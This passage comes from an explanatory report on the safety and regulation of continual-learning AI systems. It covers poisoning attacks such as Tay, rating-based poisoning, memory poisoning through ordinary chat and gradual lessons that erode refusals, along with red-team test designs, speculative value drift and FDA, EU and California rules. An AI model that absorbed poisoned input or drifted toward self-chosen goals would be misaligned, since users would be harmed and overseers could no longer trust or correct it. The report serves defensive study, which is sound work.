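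The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, which are patterns of behaviour that it settles into and then rarely leaves. A marble released on hilly ground rolls into a nearby valley, and dropping more marbles on the same slope won't reveal the valley on the other side of the hill. In an assistant with memory, stored notes affect which notes it retrieves and writes next, so a habit can reinforce itself. Users who reward the habit strengthen it further. Every simulated history might end in harmless behaviour even though a rare sequence of real conversations would lead to harmful behaviour.

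Chaos mainly prevents developers from forecasting how an individual system will behave. They might still be able to estimate how often the procedure goes wrong, much as climate scientists can estimate how often a region has droughts without predicting next year's weather. Hidden attractors make even that estimate unreliable if the simulator never generates the histories that lead to them. Developers can't rule out either problem by collecting more well-behaved runs, although a single example is enough to show that it exists.

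Nobody has established whether language models that learn in use are chaotic in this sense. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider the view that any general-purpose learner will have both problems. They reply that only experiments can settle this, and they suggest designing systems to be predictable. For example, an update rule can be contractive, which means that two copies given the same inputs become more alike. If each update removes 10% of the difference between them, only about 0.5% is left after 50 updates. That would make forecasting much easier, but the effects of old experience would fade at the same rate, which is too fast for a product that is supposed to remember its users.

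Their other suggestions are easier to reconcile with useful learning. A developer can cap a system's accumulated experience at the amount for which forecasts have proved reliable, or add a circuit-breaker that pauses or reverses learning when a monitor's confidence drops.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also argue that output filters are not enough, because a learner may develop habits that the filters miss or catch too late. The GPT-4o and goblin cases in section 2 fit this argument. Developers already explore possible behaviour through red-teaming and trial fine-tuning. Pacchiardi and colleagues concede that red-teaming has a similar aim, but say that it ignores information about how each system will be used. That is true, but how much the extra information helps will remain unclear until someone builds a sandbox and compares its forecasts with real deployments.

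### When users choose what the model learns

Some users will deliberately try to change the model, which the simulated histories so far don't account for. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot on Twitter that was meant to learn from its conversations. Within a day, users had got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Microsoft said it had stress-tested Tay and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but had overlooked the one a coordinated group of users found. Some of the worst posts came from a feature that made Tay repeat whatever a user typed, so the episode is weaker evidence about learning than people often assume. It still shows how quickly people will attack a public system that adapts to them.

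Deliberately feeding harmful examples to a learner is called poisoning, and researchers have since measured it in language models. Almog Hilel and colleagues showed in 2025 that if a developer trains on user ratings, a single user who can only write prompts and rate answers may be able to change what the model tells everyone else. That year, Shen Dong and colleagues showed that an attacker can plant misleading records in an agent's memory through ordinary conversation, without access to the memory store. These were controlled experiments, and a real product's filters might stop some of the attacks.

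Poisoning can be hard to notice because each example may look harmless. Pacchiardi and colleagues imagine a series of chemistry lessons that gradually weakens a model's refusals. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this with today's fine-tuning services, where a customer submits a whole dataset and the provider can examine it all at once. If an attacker supplies one example at a time, a filter has much less evidence for detecting the attack.

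A small share of total traffic can also be a large share of the traffic on a rare topic. Suppose 50 of the support assistant's 100,000 daily requests concern an obscure product. An attacker who adds 100 fake conversations about that product in a day contributes about 0.1% of that day's traffic, but two-thirds of the conversations from which the model learns about the product.

A developer can test an update procedure under attack by running two copies of the system, one that learns from normal simulated traffic and one that learns from the same traffic plus messages from a red team. The red team has a fixed limit, such as 20 accounts and 2,000 messages over a simulated month. The developer regularly pauses both copies and runs the same tests on them, so any consistent difference is the effect of the attack. Repeating this with different limits shows how large an attack it takes to cause a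 given fault. The test should continue after the attack stops, because the effects may last much longer.

The developer can then compare procedures, for example with and without a daily limit on how many training examples each account may contribute. With a limit of ten, submitting the 100 fake conversations in one day would require ten accounts. The results depend on the red team's skill, though. A failed attack shows only that this team couldn't succeed within this budget, and no sampling formula extends the result to better attackers.

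What counts as an attack also depends on who uses the resulting model. Poisoning a shared model harms other people, but a person who steers the learning of a private adapter gets the resulting model themselves, perhaps one that will help with something dangerous. Section 8's strict worst-case tests are justified for dangerous capabilities because someone may produce the worst variants on purpose.

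### Could a model's goals change after release?

A more speculative concern is that a system could drift towards bad goals without anyone attacking it. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a series of six posts on the forum LessWrong by Rohan Subramani and others, describes three ways this could happen in its third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* One is the spread of values through shared memory (section 8).

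Another argument starts from the training data. Before release, a developer can remove tasks that encourage bad behaviour and add tasks that encourage good behaviour. After release, the model learns from whatever job it has and becomes more like an agent that does well at that job. The post draws an analogy to salespeople, who often become more manipulative, and to employees who bill by the hour, who can become less honest about their time. It also cites some evidence, namely emergent misalignment (section 8) and an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to do a simulated student's homework without leaving obvious signs of AI use. Neither shows a deployed agent acquiring new goals from its work.

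The remaining route is reflection. An agent meant to be helpful, harmless and honest will face cases where these goals conflict, and may respond by ranking one above the others. It may also reduce its many values to one simple principle, as some people do when they adopt utilitarianism. An agent that keeps learning can store such conclusions and apply them to everything it does later, whereas a chatbot without memory loses them when the conversation ends.

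The argument holds only if agents question their basic goals as well as their plans, save their conclusions, and then act differently because of them. The post gives reasons to expect the first of these, including that developers sometimes encourage models to reflect on their values, but it reports no measurements of any of the three. It also says that several other researchers disagree about how likely reflection is to change an agent's values. A later post, *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, accurately describes the series as conceptual work. Researchers could test these hypotheses in a sandbox by giving copies of an agent conflicting goals over many simulated months and measuring what the copies do.

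The post's claim about the order of training is better supported, because it follows from the definition of continual learning. Developers now apply safety measures at the end of training, and nothing afterwards changes the model. The post calls this the last-mover advantage. In continual learning, the model trains on users' data after the safety measures have been applied. How much this weakens the safety training depends on the data and the size of the updates. Some developers also leave dangerous material out of a model's original training data, but a model that can learn after release may acquire that knowledge from its users.

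One remedy is to make safety training part of the procedure. The post suggests that a developer could repeat a small amount of character training before each redeployment, perhaps daily. If each update has to pass a release gate, safety training would again be the last stage of training before release. The developer could test whether this works by running the same histories in a sandbox with and without the safety training. If the weights change continuously, there is no last stage, and people would be using the model between rounds of safety training.

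According to the third post in the series, the risks are much smaller when updates are limited and people can read them, as they can with text notes. The post adds that continual learning would let a developer correct a fault soon after discovering it. It calls it "somewhat unlikely" that companies will release agents with unlimited, unreadable updates to the public, and suggests they may instead keep such agents for internal use and release tested snapshots. Release tests would then still protect the public, but the company's own staff would work with versions that had changed since the last full test.

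### Measuring how much a system learns

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a system gets better at its work with experience. It covers software engineering, radio signals, disease studies, database queries, poker and sales forecasting. Each task is a series of related problems with a hidden structure that the system can discover only by working on them.

In the database task, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar collection of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and some prices are in cents and others in dollars. The system may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share it leaves unused. Halfway through, the tables and formats change, so the system has to discard some of what it has learned.

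A strong model can do well without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues run each system twice. In one run it keeps its experience, and in the other it starts every problem afresh. The difference in average reward is the gain, which they divide by the room for improvement:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{with experience}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}.$$

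If a system saves 20% of its queries without experience and 40% with it, and the maximum is 100%, the normalised gain is 25%.

The best system at launch was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history of its work in its context and no special memory, which had a gain of 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% when given a notepad to manage instead. ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost the most, at $62.80 for a full run. Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, reports that Anthropic's Fable model has since outperformed systems based on Opus and Sonnet.

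The method that performed best is also the easiest to validate, because clearing the context restores the tested model. But it may not keep its lead. In his talk *Beyond Static Intelligence* (2026), Asawa says that the tasks were of medium length and may not have reached the method's limits.

Some systems failed to make good use of feedback or notes. One lowered a sales forecast after feedback suggested it was too high, then went back to the original mistake after learning that the new forecast was too low. Another had relevant notes from earlier work but dismissed them as belonging to a different study. Asawa and colleagues also found systems that held on to early mistakes despite feedback that their answers were wrong. A developer therefore can't assume that repeated corrections from users will make a system unlearn a fault.

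The first release tested only systems that learn through context or stored notes, leaving out those that update their weights. It also left out very long histories and learning about individual users, which Asawa doubts current models can simulate well enough. Its rewards measure only task performance, so a system could get a perfect score while becoming more willing to write malware.

The paired runs could also measure such side effects. A developer could give both copies the 200 refusal probes from section 6 after every ten problems. If the copy without experience refused all 200 and the copy with experience refused 190, the ten failures would probably come from what the system had learned.

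## What regulators accept for systems that keep changing

Regulators who approve learning systems face the same problem as the developers, usually with less access to the model. The US medical regulator, the FDA, approves planned changes in advance. The EU's AI Act combines advance approval with a new assessment after any substantial change. Aviation authorities have so far considered only models that have finished learning.

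### Approving a plan for changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise many medical devices before their makers can sell them. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. Release testing relies on the same assumption, as described in section 1. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission, so frequent retraining is impractical.

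A law passed in December 2022 lets a maker avoid these repeated submissions with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). When the maker applies for authorisation, it describes its planned changes and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without another submission. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the FDA's current guidance, an August 2025 reissue of a December 2024 document. Both versions divide a plan into a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The details and examples here come from the December 2024 version.

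The description lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the maker expects afterwards. The FDA recommends that it include a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. These changes must keep the device within its intended use.

The protocol sets out how the maker will collect new data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The maker sets the pass criteria in advance and keeps the test data away from the people developing the model. The maker also compares each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. This comparison is also the main defence against bio-creep in section 3.

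If an update fails its tests, the maker must record the failure and must not release the update. The maker may repeat the test if an investigation finds a cause unrelated to the plan. Retesting is sensible when a data file was corrupt, but a maker who accepts such explanations too readily gives a bad update another chance to pass.

In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change by comparing the device with and without it. The maker also explains how the changes affect one another and what they do in combination. This is manageable for five planned changes, which form ten pairs, but a model that learns something new every five hours has no list of planned changes to assess.

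A maker who departs from the plan usually needs a new submission, even if the plan includes the change itself. In one of the guidance's examples, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan includes the retraining, but the maker has to use a different method for deciding which answers are correct. The tests no longer follow the protocol, so the authorisation doesn't cover the update.

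### Fewer false alarms in intensive care

Another of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors signals such as blood pressure in intensive care and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it so that it raises fewer false alarms. An update passes if the false-alarm rate falls significantly and the sensitivity (the share of unstable episodes the software detects) stays within a set margin of the original device's.

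The guidance leaves the numbers blank. Suppose the original detects 90% of episodes and the margin is three points. The maker runs both versions on the same recorded episodes. If they are equally sensitive and disagree on 4% of episodes, the maker needs about 350 episodes for an 80% chance of passing, with a 2.5% chance of a false pass for an update exactly at the margin. (The false-alarm rate needs its own test.)

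In the first scenario, the update passes. The maker changes the label, tells users and documents the change, and needs no new submission. In the second, the retrained model can predict instability before it begins. The maker wants to advertise this but needs a new submission, because the plan included no way to test predictions. A plan therefore suits a device that improves at a listed task far more than it suits a general-purpose model that is meant to learn things nobody listed.

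The same test needs a lot of data over a long series of updates. If the maker spreads the 2.5% over an unlimited number of updates, as in section 3, the thousandth update needs roughly 1,800 episodes. If every test uses new episodes, the first thousand updates need about 1.6 million in total. Hospitals that together recorded 100 episodes a day would take 44 years to supply them.

Reusing episodes would reduce the number needed. The FDA asks makers who plan to do this how they will avoid learning too much about the test data, but it doesn't prescribe a method. Section 3's method for reusing a test set would be one candidate, provided the maker sees only whether each update passed.

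### Automatic updates and local versions

A plan must state whether people or software will implement each change. When software does so automatically, the FDA calls it continuous learning. The agency will consider plans that include it, but says they add complexity and advises makers to discuss them before applying. It also suggests that makers limit what automatic updates can do. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that an authorised plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning.

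The plan must also state whether every device will get the same change. A maker may adapt devices to one hospital or even one patient, but it must explain which local conditions justify this. In the ventilator example, the maker retrains the software for patients with a particular disorder and installs the update only at the sites where it applies. The label at each site should describe the version in use there. A new version may need a new device identifier, so a device that updated every five hours could need 1,752 identifiers a year at each site.

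The FDA expects the maker to monitor a device once it is in use. The guidance includes questions about tracking harm from each update, finding groups of patients for whom performance has fallen, and returning to an earlier version. This monitoring matters because the agency's own database of adverse events can't reveal gradual degradation, which, as *AEGIS* points out, isn't a reportable event.

US law also limits bio-creep between products. Many makers bring a device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing device, called the predicate. If the predicate has a change plan, they must compare the new device with the version the agency authorised, not one later changed under the plan. A modified version can become a predicate once the agency has cleared it in a later submission. A slow decline across products is therefore still possible, but the agency has to review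 each step.

### How many devices have a plan

Few makers have used the option. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a plan. Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who made the count, also checked the public information about these plans and found that only 72% of the plans reported all four elements they looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how the maker would notify users.

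The count doesn't distinguish automatic from manual updates, so it doesn't show whether any of the 43 devices learns continuously. The other evidence suggests this is rare, if it happens at all. *AEGIS* describes marketed devices as generally locked after authorisation, and says that even changes within an authorised scope require controlled validation.

One example of an updated device is Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, its maker retrained it under an authorised plan and tested the new version on a locked set of cases from patients who had not contributed to the training data. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original device. It also had to be no worse than the previous version, within a margin,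 for subgroups of patients.

The fixed targets prevent bio-creep in overall performance, but the subgroup check would not prevent it within subgroups if the maker compared each new version only with the one before it.

Other countries may follow the US approach. *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that an international forum of medical device regulators finalised a document on such plans in August. The document keeps the same three parts and requires changes to stay within the software's original intended use. A maker who wants to revise an authorised plan will usually need new approval.

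### What the EU counts as a substantial modification

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit decisions and medicine. Before placing one on the market, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, robustness and human oversight. For many uses, the provider does this assessment itself.

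Under Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same customer keeps using the system.

The same article makes an exception for systems that keep learning. A change to such a system and its performance doesn't count as substantial if the provider predetermined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires that description to be detailed and to explain how the provider will keep the system compliant.

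Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and retrains it every week. In its documentation, the company could specify the data used for retraining, set a minimum accuracy and limit the difference in selection rates between groups. Weekly updates within those limits would need no new assessment. If the company started using the software to decide whom to dismiss, that would change its intended purpose, and the exemption would no longer apply.

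*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description has to be. A provider who wrote only that the weights would change every week would have foreseen every update without ruling any out, much like section 7's declared region that covers all requests. Article 96 requires the European Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, which could settle how much detail is needed.

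Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. Suppose a hospital's software recommends which patients to scan. If it recommends few scans for younger patients, doctors will confirm few cases of disease among them, and the software will learn from those records that young patients rarely need scans. A regression suite built from the same records would not reveal the problem. The hospital could break this feedback loop by scanning a small random sample of patients, whatever the software recommends, and using the results to train and test the software.

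These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate.

Medical devices also fall under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has its own concept of a significant change. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* says the cost of a new assessment often leads makers to sell devices whose models never change. The reform would introduce change plans like those in the US, but only for changes the maker can anticipate when it applies, and anticipating changes is often impossible for innovative systems.

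### When a general-purpose model changes

Most assistants and coding agents aren't high-risk systems under the Act, but separate rules cover the general-purpose models behind them. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a model that its provider trains further still counts as the same model. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Training an adapter for one customer would use far less.

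The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, adds duties for the most powerful models. Before release, a signatory must write a Model Report that explains why the model's severe risks are acceptable. The signatory must update the report if it has reason to think a change has materially undermined that explanation, for example because further training has given the model new capabilities. If the signatory made the change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment before users get the new version.

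When a model updates every few hours, a single update will rarely change the risks "materially" enough to require a new report, although 1,000 updates together might. The Code partly covers this by also requiring signatories to send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip it if the model hasn't changed, but a provider whose model keeps learning could hardly claim that. Signatories also agree to run lighter evaluations between full assessments, at trigger points such as a set time or amount of training compute. Section 4 described how companies set such triggers themselves.

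Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The largest developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. The law doesn't set a threshold for substantial modification, but these developers must also publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they decide when a modification is substantial.

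SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model can therefore become a frontier model by learning after release. If its original training used 90% of the threshold and each day's updates add 0.1% of the original compute, it will exceed the threshold in less than four months.

The law also covers models that the public never uses. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. This requirement would apply to a learning agent that a company keeps for its own staff, which section 9 described as a likely compromise.

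New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Lawmakers amended it to follow California's approach closely, so it will probably treat modified models much as California does.

### Aviation keeps learning on the ground

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limited its 2024 guidance on machine learning to models that finish training before approval and then stay frozen. The aviation standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE set the same limit in their joint draft standard, ARP6983/ED-324. In November 2025, EASA proposed formal rules on trustworthy AI that build on its earlier guidance. Models that keep learning in operation therefore still appear to have no established route to approval.

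The required safety level helps to explain this caution. On a large passenger aircraft, a failure that could cause a catastrophe must be extremely improbable, which regulators usually interpret as less than one in a billion flight hours. By the calculation in section 5, testing alone would need about 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. Engineers therefore rely on how they designed and built the system as well as on tests. If a model changes itself in flight, the evidence from its development no longer describes the model that is flying. (NASA's F-15 in section 6 did learn in the air, but only as an experiment.)

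The restriction limits where the model learns but still allows retraining. An airline could record data from its flights, and the maker could train a new version on the ground and seek approval for it as a design change. This is the same loop Cursor uses, with a much slower and stricter approval process.

### Evidence for the thousandth update

The rules differ most in what they require late in a long series of updates and in how they apply to a version that only one user or site has.

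| Rule | The thousandth update | A version for one user or site |
|---|---|---|
| US change plan | The tests in the plan, with comparisons to the original and the last version | The same, plus the local conditions that justify the change |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No new assessment if the documentation covers the change, otherwise a full one | No separate standard |
| EU Code of Practice | A full risk assessment if the change materially undermines the last one, and regular updated reports on the most capable models | No separate standard |
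| California's SB 53 | A new transparency report if the developer's own criteria make the change substantial | No separate standard |
| EASA | Approval as a design change, after training on the ground | No established route if the version learns in service |

Current methods can meet the US standard for a narrow device that people update a few times a year, as Fibresolve's maker did. They could also support a long series of updates if the maker had enough new test cases.

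Automatic updates need evidence about versions that don't exist yet. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues propose their guaranteed region of weights, described in section 7, partly as evidence for regulators. They define a safe update procedure as one that keeps the model's performance at the required level whatever data the model trains on. Such a region could serve as the boundary the FDA suggests for automatic updates. But the method doesn't yet work for whole language models. Protecting several tasks also requires the weights to stay inside every task's region, which leaves less room to learn as tasks are added.

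Usama and Qadir argue that both the US plans and the EU exemption assume there is evidence that an update changed behaviour only where its developer said it would. They knew of no earlier method that provided this evidence for language models. Their declared change envelopes (section 7) provide it for multiple-choice decisions but not for open-ended chat. A regulator would still need other tests to learn whether the intended changes were good.

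Local versions are harder to validate because each site has few cases. If one hospital records one unstable episode a day, the 350 episodes in the worked example would take almost a year to collect, and they would cover only one update. For one patient's own version, there would never be enough evidence. The maker can pool results across sites to limit the share of bad versions, but not to certify any one hospital's version (section 8). Neither the FDA's guidance nor the AI Act sets an acceptable share of bad local versions, and without one a maker can't know how many sites to test.

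For general-purpose models, the Code and SB 53 leave the developer to judge whether a change is large enough to matter. The developer could base that judgment on a measurable limit on total drift from the last fully assessed version, as in section 7. Because California requires developers to publish their criteria, outsiders could then see the limit. However, such a limit can miss rare harms (section 7), which these rules are mainly meant to catch, so the developer would also have to test for those directly.
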